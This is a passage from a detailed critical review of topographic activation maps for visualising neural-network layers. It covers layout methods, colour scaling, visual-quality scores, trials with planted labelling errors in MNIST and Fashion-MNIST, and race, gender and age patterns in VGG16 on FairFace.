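The five hybrids avoid the conflict by handling similarity and spacing in separate steps. Each takes its starting positions from one of the five existing methods, which accounts for similarity, and then applies only the local force to adjust the spacing. This removes the need to tune one goal against the other.

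### The comparison on handwritten digits

Krug and colleagues first ruled out the five unspread methods by eye, because their layouts had gaps and irregular outlines. They then scored the maps from the force-only method and the five hybrids on how few, large and compact their coloured regions were. As a baseline, they spread out units that had started at random positions. They computed every layout 100 times from the same activations. One test used the 128-unit network, and another used a small convolutional network with 128 feature maps per layer.

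In the 128-unit network, UMAP and t-SNE followed by spreading scored best. The hybrids that began with PCA, the self-organizing map or the co-activation graph scored in the middle, and the force-only method scored only slightly better than the random baseline.

The results for convolutional networks were less consistent. The 2022 paper tested the first layer of a network with two convolutional layers. UMAP plus spreading ranked first on all four scores, and t-SNE plus spreading often scored lower than the hybrids based on PCA and the self-organizing map. Krug's thesis used a network with three convolutional layers, trained on the padded digits, and a newer score that also reflects the regions' shape. PCA plus spreading had the highest average, and UMAP plus spreading came second but produced the best individual maps.

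Krug still recommends UMAP because it did well in both kinds of network. That is a reasonable basis for a default, but the evidence is narrow. The tests covered handwritten digits and layers of 128 units, while the face studies use layers many times wider in networks trained on photographs. The scores also measure only how easy a map is to read. PCA plus spreading remains a serious alternative for convolutional layers, especially because its first step is quick and repeatable.

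Scores varied widely from run to run, even for PCA plus spreading, which surprised Krug because PCA always gives the same coordinates. She suspects that two units sometimes come too close in one step and then repel each other too violently, "due to the cubic influence of the distance" in the repulsion term. But in the published formula the cube is in the attraction term, and repulsion between two units cannot exceed 15. Because the force is averaged over the 127 other units, one close pair adds at most about 0.12 to it. The formula also has no random element, so identical starting positions should give identical maps. The variation must therefore come from something in the software that the equations omit, or from tiny rounding differences that grow over 1,000 steps.

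A single layout is one of many possible ones. Another run could join two regions or split one, but it would not change how strongly a group activates any unit, because those values come from the profiles. It also would not favour one group's colours over another's, since all groups share the layout. Repeating the layout a few times takes little computation and can show whether a striking region is stable.

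### Computing time and wide layers

Krug reports how long it took to compute 100 layouts of the 128-unit layer:

| Method | 100 layouts | Average per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Force only | 2 minutes | about 1 second |
| UMAP plus spreading | 43 minutes | about 26 seconds |
| t-SNE plus spreading | almost 5 hours | about 3 minutes |

By her more exact figures, UMAP plus spreading took 27 times as long as the force-only method, and t-SNE plus spreading took 183 times as long. The difference hardly matters for a single map, but every layer needs its own layout, and a deep network has dozens of layers.

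The width of a layer affects computing time more than the depth of the network. The time to compute activation profiles grows in proportion to the number of units, but a layout compares units in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the width. A layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs, one of 512 has 130,816, and the first fully connected layer of VGG16, with 4,096 units, has nearly 8.4 million. The spreading step recalculates the distances between all pairs 1,000 times.

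Computing a layout takes more computation for convolutional layers because each unit has a longer list of values. In their 2025 study, Krug and Stober based each layout on all 126 combined groups. At the fourth pooling layer of VGG16, each feature map has 14 by 14 values, so each of the 512 units has 24,696 values across the groups. They then used the same layout for the merged groups.

A layout fits the groups it was computed from and may fit other groups less well. In one experiment, Krug split MNIST images by digit, by the network's confidence and by whether its answer was correct, and computed the layout from these small groups. When she coloured the same layout for each of the ten digits as a whole, some digits, such as the eight, showed no clear regions. She attributes this partly to the choice of layout.

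### Matching layouts across layers

The layouts of separate layers have no common orientation, because top and bottom have no meaning on a map. Krug proposes aligning them with Procrustes superimposition, which shifts, rotates and resizes one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. The layouts already have the same size and position, so only rotation is needed. She rotates the second layer's layout to minimise the mean squared difference between its coloured maps and the first layer's across all groups.

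The rotated maps are easier to compare, but matching colours do not mean that one region influences the other. The influence of one unit on the next depends on its activation multiplied by the weight between them. A unit with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the next unit's sum, while a unit with an activation of 1 and a weight of −5 adds −5. As Krug points out, a strongly active region may therefore have little influence on the region that lines up with it. Taking the weights into account would require a value for every pair of units in the two layers, and in convolutional layers each connection is a whole filter instead of a single number. It would also add another goal to a layout procedure that already worked poorly with two.

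Rotation also cannot turn a projection into its mirror image, which is an equally good projection.

Rauber and his co-authors faced a similar problem when they mapped images layer by layer. They note that small changes in the data can make t-SNE move whole clusters, and that aligning the maps afterwards cannot undo this. Starting each projection from the previous one also failed, because later projections began from better positions and looked better for that reason alone. They instead started every layer from the same arrangement of the images. This does not work for maps of units, because the same images pass through every layer but each layer has its own units.

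### Keeping one layout during training

Training changes only the weights of the units, not the units themselves, so one layout can work for all of training. Krug trained the 128-unit network on MNIST for one pass through the data and saved it after each of the 1,875 batches. She computed a layout from the final state with UMAP plus spreading, and used it to show the activations at earlier stages in colour.

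The first shapes appeared after about 20 batches and became more distinct by about batch 120. After batch 500 the maps changed very little. The maps for the digits one and four settled early, while those for zero and six were still losing some active regions towards the end. Krug takes this as a sign that some digits were easier for the network to learn than others.

Some of the apparent growth of order comes from the method. The layout places units together if they respond alike at the end of training, so earlier states are bound to look more scattered, even if the units formed equally clear but different groups at the time. Krug recognises that using a fixed layout means assuming each unit's final role from the outset. Changes between maps with the same layout are still real changes in activation, and the late changes for zero and six show that some units' responses had not yet settled.

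A fresh layout at every step would reflect each state better, but the maps would no longer be comparable. Krug considers a compromise: starting each layout from the previous one and letting it move only slightly. The layout would lag behind the network if the movements were too small, and successive maps would no longer match if they were too large. She leaves this to future work. Storage is also an obstacle, because the earlier states must be kept until training ends and the final layout can be computed. Even for this tiny network, the 1,875 saved copies took up about 2.4 gigabytes.

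## Colouring the map and measuring its visual quality

The finished layout gives every unit a position but no colour. Colouring it requires choosing a colour scale, a way to colour the space between units and a single number to represent each feature map. These choices don't change the activations, but they can make the same difference between groups look large or disappear.

### The ends of the colour scale

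For each layer, Krug finds the largest absolute value in all the groups' activation profiles and runs the colour scale from minus that value to plus that value. If the most extreme value is −4, then −4 is full blue, 0 is white and +4 is full red, even if no unit reaches +4. All groups share the scale, so a given shade means the same value on each group's map, though it can mean a different value in another layer or experiment.

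*The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) recommends a colour scale with a neutral middle for values on either side of a meaningful zero. It also advises against pairing red with green, because about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency. Red and blue avoid that problem, but both ends of the scale turn dark in a black-and-white print, so readers can no longer tell values above the average from those below it.

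The choice of zero point matters more on an activation map than on a scalp map. In EEG, changing the reference electrode shifts every value by the same amount, so the pattern of peaks and troughs stays the same, as Michel explains in *High-resolution EEG* (2019). On an activation map, comparing a different set of groups shifts each unit's value by a different amount, which can change the pattern.

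Because the ends of the scale come from the data, the most extreme unit always gets full colour. A layer with profile values between −0.01 and 0.01 can produce maps as vivid as those from a layer with values between −10 and 10. An EEG study, *Evaluating frontoparietal network topography for diagnostic markers of Alzheimer’s disease*, cautions that high-contrast colours can make quite small differences look substantial. A colour bar with numbers is the simplest safeguard, and Crameri and colleagues compare leaving it out to leaving the labels off an axis. Another safeguard is to draw random groups on the same scale as the real ones, as Krug and colleagues did in 2023, so that weak chance differences look pale.

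A single outlier has the opposite effect. If one unit reaches 20 and all the others stay within 2 of zero, the others use only a tenth of the scale and the map looks almost white. Krug and Stober therefore clipped the scale in 2025. They calculated the 0.5 and 99.5 percentiles of all the profile values and set both ends of the scale by whichever was further from zero. With percentiles of −2 and 3, for example, the scale would run from −3 to 3, and every value above 3 would have the same full red.

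Clipping makes moderate differences easier to see but hides how far the extremes go. At the fourth pooling layer of VGG16, the 126 combined groups and 512 feature maps give 64,512 averages to colour. If the percentiles refer to these averages, about 323 of them lie beyond one end of the scale. If all 323 belonged to one group, they would cover 63% of that group's map, and a reader could not tell whether the group was slightly or vastly more extreme than the next.

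Crameri and colleagues note that adjoining colours can alter how each one appears, so even with a shared scale, a pale patch may look different inside a red region than inside a blue one. They also show that a scale with uneven steps creates false boundaries in some places and hides variation in others. With a common rainbow scale, the resulting visual error can exceed 7% of the displayed range. A diverging scale can also obscure fine detail. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* shows a finely patterned signal that is easier to make out in shades of a single colour.

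### Filling the space between units

Krug and colleagues turn the coloured points into a picture by interpolating linearly on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. A pixel halfway between units with values of 2 and 4 has the colour for 3. A pixel halfway between units with values of 3 and −3 is white, although neither unit is near average. A narrow white strip between red and blue may therefore contain no unspecific units, while a broad white area usually contains many units close to their average.

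The spreading step limits the distortion from empty gaps but does not improve resolution. The 4,096 neurons in VGG16's first fully connected layer have fewer than two pixels each. One strongly selective neuron among unselective neighbours would be almost invisible, however much it mattered to the network's decisions. Very small layers have too few units to form a detailed map. For this reason, Krug gave her digit classifiers 128 feature maps per layer, although fewer would have been enough for the task.

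Researchers can read too much into coloured maps, as they did with EEG maps. According to Michel, advocates promoted EEG maps heavily in the late 1970s and early 1980s as an easy way to locate altered brain function. Over-interpretation of the pictures discredited the method, but it regained its standing as researchers developed quantitative ways to compare maps.

### Turning a feature map into one colour

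For each group, a neuron has one profile value, but a feature map has a grid of them. Krug tested four ways to reduce the grid to a single number: its mean, its maximum, the value at its centre, and the value at a random position. The random position was the same for every feature map and served as a baseline.

Suppose a feature map has 3 by 3 positions, and group A's profile is 4 at the centre and −0.5 at the other eight positions. Group B's profile has the same values with opposite signs, as is always the case with only two equally weighted groups.

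| | Mean | Maximum | Centre | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 in eight of nine cases |
| Group B | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 in eight of nine cases |

Averaging makes the unit white for both groups, although they differ at every position. Taking the maximum makes it red for both, although their profiles are exact opposites. The centre value shows the contrast here only because the pattern is in the centre.

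The maximum performed badly on the digits for the same reason as in the table. A group with below-average activity overall is still likely to exceed the average somewhere in the grid, so the maximum is nearly always positive. The maps had large red areas that looked similar for every digit, and Krug calls them "useless". The mean and the centre value gave similar results. She had expected the centre value to work especially well after alignment by saliency, which moves the most relevant position to the centre, but found no benefit. She chose the mean because it is more common in the literature.

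Taking the mean can hide the responses of filters that detect small, specific patterns. At the second pooling layer of VGG16, each feature map has 3,136 positions. If a group's activations exceed the average by 10 at 30 of these positions and equal it elsewhere, the mean difference is only about 0.1. Krug acknowledges that one value may represent a large feature map poorly and suggests analysing patches of the input separately, which she leaves to future work.

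Using the mean also creates a mismatch between positions and colours, because positions depend on whole grids while colours depend on only one average per group. Feature maps with nearly identical grids have nearly identical averages, so true neighbours should have similar colours. But filters that respond to different parts of a face can have the same averages and still lie far apart. Two separate red regions may therefore differ only in where on the image their units respond.

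Computing the layout from the averages would remove the mismatch, but it would also place such filters together.

### Five measures of visual quality

To compare layout methods, the Magdeburg group needed a number for how easy a map is to read. Krug and colleagues consider a map good if it has a few distinguishable regions that together cover a large area. They examined five measures:

- Blur error: blur the image at ten strengths, with radii from 2 to 20 pixels, and compute the mean squared difference from the original each time. The score is the area under the curve of these errors. Lower is better, because it means that pixels resemble their surroundings.
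- Resize error: shrink the image to ten sizes between 55 by 55 and 10 by 10 pixels, enlarge it again and compute the error in the same way. This preserves edges better than blurring does, so clear boundaries between regions add less to the error.
- Component count: count the separate red and blue regions, ignoring specks smaller than 10 pixels. Fewer is better.
- Component size: divide the average area of these regions by 7,854 pixels, the area of the full disc. Larger is better.
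- Size-weighted convexity: combine the area of each region with a measure of how compact its outline is. Higher is better.

None of these measures is reliable on its own. A completely white map would have no blur or resize error, and a map with one tiny red patch would have an excellent component count.

The last three measures depend on a threshold that separates coloured regions from the white background. Each pixel has red, green and blue channels with values from 0 to 255. All three are 255 in white, and the blue channel falls as white turns to red. Krug counts a pixel as part of a red region if its blue channel is below 230, and as part of a blue region if its red channel is below 230. She chose this threshold to match her own perception of regions. If the scale runs evenly from white to pure red, a pixel counts as red when its value is above about 10% of the scale's maximum. Krug and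 colleagues used a threshold of 240 in 2023, which corresponds to about 6%.

A faint pink region therefore counts as much as a deep red one of the same shape. Clipping the colour scale can also change the scores, because lowering its ends pushes more pixels past the threshold. Both effects are unrelated to the layout.

### How size-weighted convexity works

The convex hull of a region is the outline that a rubber band would form around it. Dividing the length of the hull by the region's perimeter gives 1 for a disc or any other shape without dents, and less for a shape with bays and arms. In Krug's thesis, the score for one colour with $K$ regions is

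$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A_k}{7854}\cdot\frac{h_k}{p_k}$$

where $A_k$ is the area of region $k$ in pixels, $h_k$ the length of its hull and $p_k$ its perimeter. The map's score is the average of the red and blue scores, or the score of one colour if the other has no regions. In their 2023 workshop paper, Krug and colleagues instead describe a plain weighted sum, without dividing by the number of regions.

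Take a map whose only coloured region covers 2,000 pixels and has a hull-to-perimeter ratio of 0.8. Both versions give 2,000/7,854 × 0.8 = 0.20. Now cut the region into two equal halves that each still have a ratio of 0.8. Each half contributes 0.10, so the workshop paper's sum remains 0.20, but the thesis's version falls to 0.10. The table adds three more cases:

| Map | Weighted sum (workshop paper) | Averaged version (thesis) |
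|---|---|---|
| One red region of 2,000 pixels, ratio 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same region cut into two halves, each with ratio 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One red and one blue region, each 2,000 pixels with ratio 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Whole disc red, ratio 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the disc red and half blue, ratio 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Scores from the two publications are therefore not comparable, even before allowing for the different thresholds.

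The last two rows show a more serious problem. Krug describes the measure as optimal for one red and one blue region that are perfectly convex and together fill the disc. Her printed formula gives that map only half the score of an entirely red disc. Yet Krug and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a map with a single large region is uninformative because there is nothing to distinguish. The workshop paper's version is not much better, since it gives both maps the same score.

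This helps explain why the nearly all-red maps from maximum values scored so well. Even the random layouts often scored highly with this colouring. On average they outscored two of the six similarity-based layout methods, which Krug takes as a sign that the maximum is unsuitable.

### Choosing the measure from nine drawings

Krug and colleagues chose size-weighted convexity by applying all five measures to nine hand-drawn maps, having decided in advance how good each map should be. Two maps were ideal, and one was poor and hard to read. Another had a few large, interwoven regions. Two looked like realistic good maps and differed only in a small gap that split the blue region. Two had nested regions, and the last had only sparse patches of colour.

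Size-weighted convexity fitted these expectations best. It was highest for the ideal maps and lowest for the poor and sparse ones. Convexity was included to detect interwoven regions, but the size-weighted version hardly distinguished the interwoven map from the realistic good ones. Krug suspects that the good maps scored lower because they contained more white.

The formula supports her explanation, because a large area can make up for a bad shape. In both versions, a red and a blue region that fill the disc but are so interwoven that their ratios are only 0.5 score the same as two convex regions that fill half of it.

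The small gap is also a problem for the thesis's version. The authors wanted the gap to have little effect, but when it splits one of two equally good regions into similar halves, the map's score falls by about a quarter. The same split would barely change the workshop paper's sum.

Nine drawings, judged only by the people who made them, are weak evidence for a measure of readability. Krug recognised that the examples might not be representative and repeated her comparisons with all five measures. Component count and size together supported the findings from size-weighted convexity, but the blur and resize errors disagreed in several cases. The agreement with component count and size is weaker support than it seems, because size-weighted convexity is itself calculated from the areas of the regions and, in the thesis, their number.

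### High scores for less informative data

Krug and colleagues state that high visual quality "does not imply quality of the activations themselves". In Krug's results with the MNIST digits, for example, centred digits gave the clearest group averages, but their maps had the lowest size-weighted convexity. The maps for randomly positioned, unaligned digits had the highest, although the differences were small. She suspects that averaging unaligned digits evens out the activations, which makes the regions smoother but less specific to any digit.

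Comparing ways of choosing the colour value supports the same conclusion. For the unaligned digits, taking the value from a random position in each feature map gave about the same blur and resize errors as taking the mean. Krug infers that the underlying values carried little information. For the centred and aligned digits, the random position did clearly worse than the mean.

Scores can also fall when a layer becomes more informative. In the network trained on centred digits, size-weighted convexity decreased from the first convolutional layer to the third. The feature maps shrink from layer to layer, and Krug suggests that averages over smaller grids are more specific to each digit. The topographic maps then break into more separate regions, which lowers their measured quality. A layer with more units can also score lower because each unit covers a smaller part of the map and the outlines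 of regions become more ragged.

For these reasons, Krug advises against comparing maps or their scores directly between layers or networks. The scores are most useful for comparing layouts of the same layer that use the same activation profiles and colour scale.

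## Reading the maps, with trials on planted labelling errors

Readers interpret a group's activation map by comparing it with other groups' maps for the same layer of the same network. Such comparisons do not work between layers or networks, because their units, layouts and colour scales differ.

### Rules for reading a set of maps

Twenty maps make 190 pairs, which are hard to compare by eye if the maps are in random order. Krug therefore sorts the groups by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each group as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two most similar clusters until only one remains. A dendrogram is a tree diagram of these joins, and the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were. Either branch of a join can come first, so neighbours in the row are not necessarily alike, but readers can check the height of the join between them.

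A small group may stand apart only because it has few examples. When Krug clustered the letters in a speech recognition network, one layer separated "j" from all the others. She suspects this is an artefact, because "j" was the rarest letter, with only 160 examples.

Krug and Stober suggest that if all the maps look alike, the network should find the groups hard to tell apart, which they read as a sign of little bias. If every map is different, the groups are easy to separate, but a decision learned for one group is less likely to carry over to another. If only some of the maps look alike, the network will probably confuse those groups, which Krug and Stober also count as a bias. None of these readings is certain, because they draw conclusions about individual images from group averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap almost completely.

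The spreading step fills the disc, so a region that stays white in every map contains units that do not separate the chosen groups. For a clothing classifier, Krug and colleagues suggest that either the network has more units than it needs or some units are stuck at zero for every input. In a thesis, Krug considers the first explanation unlikely because the network classified only 84.79% of its training images correctly. For maps of faces, Krug and colleagues add that such units may respond to features that faces lack. Krug mentions units with zero profiles as candidates for removal, but maps of faces alone would be a poor basis for removing units from a classifier that also has to recognise dogs and cars.

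Because of the spreading step, the distance between two units on the finished map does not measure their similarity. Krug draws conclusions from the maps only about the similarity of groups. Comparing two units' columns in the profile matrix shows whether they respond alike.

### T-shirts labelled as trousers

Krug and her co-authors tested the maps on two labelling errors they had planted. In one trial, they trained a network on the original training data from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They then changed the labels of 900 of the 1,000 T-shirts in the test set to "trouser". For each label, they separated the images the network classified correctly from those it classified wrongly, which gave 20 groups with one map each.

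Krug looks for two signs of wrong test labels. The wrongly classified images of a label should produce a very different map from the correctly classified ones, and that map should resemble the map of another category. For bags, T-shirts and trousers, the maps of wrongly and correctly classified images differed greatly. Only the map of the wrongly classified "trousers" also resembled that of another category, correctly classified T-shirts, and most of those "trousers" were in fact T-shirts.

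A large difference alone can have other causes. Krug suggests that the test images may differ from the training images, in which case developers could add some of the unusual ones to the training data or give them their own category. The difference could also be due to chance, since only 100 test images kept the T-shirt label and, at the network's overall error rate of about 16%, only about 16 of them would be wrongly classified.

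### Zeros labelled as ones

In the digit trial, Krug and her co-authors relabelled 90% of the zeros in the MNIST training set as ones and left the test labels unchanged. They trained a network with one hidden layer on the altered set and drew maps for the test images. This time, the maps of correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked alike.

The labelling errors show up in opposite ways in the two trials because a test image's label determines its group but doesn't affect the activations it produces. The wrongly classified "trousers" were mostly pictures of T-shirts, and a properly trained network responded to them as T-shirts. In the digit trial, both groups contained real zeros, and the hidden layer responded to them in much the same way. The output layer, trained on false labels, turned these similar activations into different answers.

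| | False test labels | False training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly and wrongly classified images with the affected label | Look different | Look alike |
| Another category that resembles the wrongly classified images | The true category | Typically none |

Separating right from wrong answers points to a problem with the zeros but does not identify the false label. To find the label, Krug arranged the maps like a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. Each cell holds the map for one combination, or is empty if the network never made that mistake. The map for zeros classified as ones closely resembled the map for correctly classified zeros, which identified "one" as the false label.

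An ordinary confusion matrix would also have shown that the network took many zeros for ones and, in the clothing trial, that it classified hundreds of "trousers" as T-shirts. But a matrix contains only counts, which cannot show whether the errors are in the training or the test labels. The maps can, because the false trousers look like T-shirts while the misclassified zeros still look like zeros. With photographs, opening a few of the files would answer the question faster. The maps are more useful for data that people cannot judge at a glance, which was Krug's original reason for developing the method.

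### Weaknesses of the two trials

Krug calls the number of false labels "unrealistically high" and chose it to make the maps easier to understand. Smaller errors would be harder to see because ordinary mistakes dilute them. Suppose the network misclassifies 160 of the 1,000 real trousers, in line with its overall error rate, and all the relabelled T-shirts count as errors:

| T-shirts relabelled as trousers | Share of T-shirts among the wrongly classified "trousers" |
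|---|---|
| 900 | 85% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 10 | 6% |

With 10 false labels, the map would show almost only misclassified trousers. If trousers are easier to recognise than other clothing, fewer would be misclassified, and the false labels would be less diluted.

Sneakers and ankle boots showed the sign of false training labels although nobody had altered their labels. Krug attributes this to the network's difficulty in telling the two categories apart, and suggests merging them or enlarging the network. Anyone relying on that sign alone would have wrongly suspected two of the ten categories. Comparing different categories might help, since sneakers resemble ankle boots but mislabelled zeros should not resemble ones. The trials do not show how often this check would work, because the people who read the maps had planted the errors and knew where to look.

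The published accounts also disagree about the clothing network. According to the conference paper that introduced the maps, both trials used a network with one fully connected hidden layer and 200 images per group. Krug's thesis describes a convolutional network for the clothing trial, with maps of its first convolutional layer. Both texts report a white region in the upper left and the same confusion of sneakers with ankle boots, so they probably show the same maps. If so, one description is wrong, and it is unclear whether the points on those maps are neurons or feature maps.

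### Planted faults in tests of other methods

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter test of explanation methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, flipping 10% of the training labels in a set of bird and dog photographs. The methods highlight the pixels behind a decision, and the researchers compared the highlights for the same image after training with its correct label and after training with the wrong one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99, so the highlights were little help in spotting a false label.

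Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to judge whether classifiers were ready for sale. Participants rejected the network trained on false labels, but overwhelmingly because of its wrong predictions. This matters for the Magdeburg trials because readers there already had much of the same information from images sorted by whether the network was right.

False cues are another kind of planted fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time. Pixel-highlighting methods could find a visible tag when the image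 contained it, but they did poorly with blur. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

In the accompanying study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network. Without a warning about false cues, the median rating for faulty networks was 3 with any of the three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, only one of the methods, TCAV, led participants to reject a faulty network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user names. In the labelling trials, Krug and her co-authors were even better placed than the warned participants, because they knew exactly which fault to expect.

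*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing methods of every type. Later work has varied the share of training images that contain the planted cue. For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers pasted a patch onto a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. As the share rose, the network mistook more ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) places a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each category's training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and trains a separate classifier at each step.

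A planted fault is a fair test only if the network has learned it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five false cues in sound recordings and found that the networks had learned four of them. Its method clearly identified three of these. For the fourth, the sound of wind, it reported only a continuous sound. The method raised no false alarms for networks that had not learned a false cue.

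### Evidence on human readers

The evidence on how well people read topographic activation maps is informal. Krug gathered unstructured feedback from scientists, people in industry and lay visitors at conferences, trade fairs and outreach events. Most audiences responded well to the idea and the look of the maps, but newcomers needed an expert to guide them through the details.

That experience is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the paper that introduced the maps, which describes the technique as "interpretable without expert knowledge in Machine Learning". The paper's conclusion is more cautious, saying that drawing useful insight from the maps takes practice and recommending starting with toy examples. In their study of bias in VGG16, Krug and colleagues again expected the maps to be useful to non-experts, but they did not test this.

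Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that an appealing picture is not enough to help people notice bias. For *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), researchers showed non-experts five kinds of visualization of biased models. Visualizations that people understood better made them notice more bias and trust the models less. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a crowdsourced experiment on persuasive but uninformative content in explanations, and its title summarizes the result. The smooth, brain-like look of activation maps might also persuade people of more than the data support, though this is conjecture.

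### A stronger trial

A more convincing trial would use many networks, some with no planted fault and others with false labels at rates such as 1%, 5% and 20%, spread over different pairs of categories. Readers who did not know which networks were faulty would mark the labels they found suspicious, and the organisers would count missed faults and false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10% per label, a reader would raise at least one false alarm in 65% of faultless networks with ten labels, if the alarms are independent.

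The trial also needs comparison groups. In the experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants saw an explanation while learning how a network behaves, some saw none, and some saw an uninformative map. Nobody saw explanations during the test. Evaluating one method this way cost about $50 per test scenario, so expense is not a serious obstacle.

For topographic maps, one comparison group could receive only the confusion matrix. Another could receive maps with the same colours but the units shuffled across the disc. If this second group found as many faults as readers of the original maps, the layout would not be helping readers find faults.

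## Race, gender and age in the activations of VGG16

Maps of faces are harder to check than maps of planted labelling errors, because nobody knows in advance what a network's activations for different people should look like. Krug and colleagues first tried mapping faces in the 2022 paper that introduced the maps, and did so again in a 2023 workshop paper. Krug gives the fullest account in her 2024 thesis.

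All three texts study VGG16, which dates from 2014. Krug and Stober acknowledged in 2025 that more advanced classifiers were available and added ResNet50 and InceptionV3, which are only slightly newer. The results below describe one old network, although developers have often used it as a feature extractor.

### The experiment

Krug used VGG16 trained on ImageNet, without further training, and grouped the FairFace images separately by race, gender and age. She drew 500 images at random from each group and made maps for the second and fifth pooling layers, which she labels layers 6 and 18 in her figures. The second has 128 feature maps of 56 by 56 values, and the fifth has 512 feature maps of 7 by 7.

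As a baseline, she added several groups of faces drawn at random, regardless of label. These random groups use the same colour scale as the real groups for the same attribute and layer, so readers can compare colour strength directly.

The figure of 500 cannot be right for every age band. Krug took her images only from FairFace's validation set, which has 10,955 images. In the training set, 842 of 86,744 images show people over 70. At that rate, the validation set would contain only about 106. She must have used a smaller group for the over-70 band or used some images more than once.

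### Race

In the fifth pooling layer, the maps for Black and Indian faces were very similar, and so were the maps for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic faces. To Krug's surprise, White and Middle Eastern faces produced no clear pattern. In the second pooling layer, she saw a separate pattern for each race label, with only a small active region shared by Black and Indian faces. She concludes that the deeper layers have a racial bias and that a network built on them might base its decisions on these similarities.

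Here, Krug treats resemblance between some groups as the sign of bias. But the groups' separate patterns in the early layer could let a new network tell them apart, so that layer has representational bias too.

Krug suggests that White and Middle Eastern faces lack a clear pattern because VGG16 represents them more individually. Averaging would then cancel much of the response. Another possibility is that the averages for these two groups simply lie close to the average for all seven. Suppose a unit has these mean activations:

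| Group | Mean activation | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Indian | 6 each | 3 |
| White, Middle Eastern | 3 each | 0 |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian, Latino Hispanic | 1 each | −2 |

The overall mean is 3, so the unit is white on the maps for White and Middle Eastern faces, even if every one of those faces activates it by exactly 3. The result also depends on how finely FairFace divides people into groups. If East Asian and Southeast Asian were a single group, the overall mean would rise to 3.33 and the unit would turn slightly blue on the White and Middle Eastern maps.

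### Gender

The maps for female and male faces were almost exact opposites, but the subtraction makes this true of any two groups, so only the strength of the colours can be informative. In the second pooling layer, the colours were hardly stronger than those for the random groups. In the fifth, they were clearly stronger, and Krug infers that the deeper layer distinguishes between the two labels.

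The early layer may still hold information about gender despite its weak result. Averaging each of its feature maps over 3,136 positions, compared with 49 in the fifth pooling layer, could hide a difference confined to the hairline or jaw.

### Age

Neighbouring age bands produced similar maps. In the second pooling layer, Krug saw three clusters: 0–2, 10–49 and over 50. She does not say where the 3–9 band belongs. In the fifth pooling layer, the maps changed more gradually with age, and the youngest and oldest groups differed most from the average.

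The youngest and oldest groups should have the strongest colours even if activations change by the same amount from each age band to the next. For example, if a unit's mean activation rises by 1 with each band, the nine profile values after the subtraction run from −4 for ages 0–2 to 4 for people over 70, with 0 for ages 30–39.

The gradual order is better evidence that the network responds to something related to age, because the method does not use the order of the bands and random groups would be unlikely to fall into that order. Krug also infers that no age group is at a systematic disadvantage, though she warns that a network built on these activations could still learn biased decisions. Her warning is sound, but activations alone cannot show whether anyone is at a disadvantage, because that depends on the decisions.

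### Two readings of the same early layer

The published findings on race in the early layer differ. In the 2022 paper, Krug and colleagues found that the maps for East Asian, Southeast Asian and White faces resembled each other, as did the maps for Indian and Black faces. They found it hard to distinguish the map for Latino Hispanic faces from that of a random group. In the 2023 workshop paper, they instead reported a specific pattern for each race label, and the thesis reports the same.

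The difference affects the claim that racial similarities appear in deeper layers. On the earlier reading, Black and Indian faces already look alike in the second pooling layer, as do East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. The main changes in deeper layers are then that White faces leave the second cluster and Latino Hispanic faces join it.

The researchers may have drawn different images, or they may have judged similar pictures differently, perhaps because a new layout had moved the units. In the first case the patterns are unstable, and in the second even the maps' inventors cannot read them consistently. Either way, a visual impression of one set of maps is weak evidence about which groups a network treats alike.

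A table of the cosine similarities between the seven groups' profiles, one for each of the 21 pairs, would help to settle the matter. Because of the subtraction, seven equally strong profiles have an average similarity of about −0.17, so a similarity of zero would be slightly higher than expected. Repeating the calculation with new random samples would show which similarities are stable.

The early layer might group East Asian and White faces together partly because of skin tone, since it responds to simple patterns such as colour. In the paper that presents the *FairFace* dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) measured skin colour in the photographs and found that it could not separate East Asian from White faces. Skin tone alone would not explain why White faces are outside the East Asian cluster in the deep layer.

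People and other networks group faces differently from VGG16. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), 19 people identified the race of White, Black and Asian faces with accuracies of 89% to 97% but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The latter three groups also overlapped more in the internal activations of a classifier trained on FairFace. In VGG16's deep layer, Indian faces resemble Black faces, Latino Hispanic faces resemble the two Asian groups, and Middle Eastern faces have no clear pattern. These results are compatible because VGG16 learned to recognise objects, not race, but they mean that its groupings may not hold for other networks.

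### The argument from random groups

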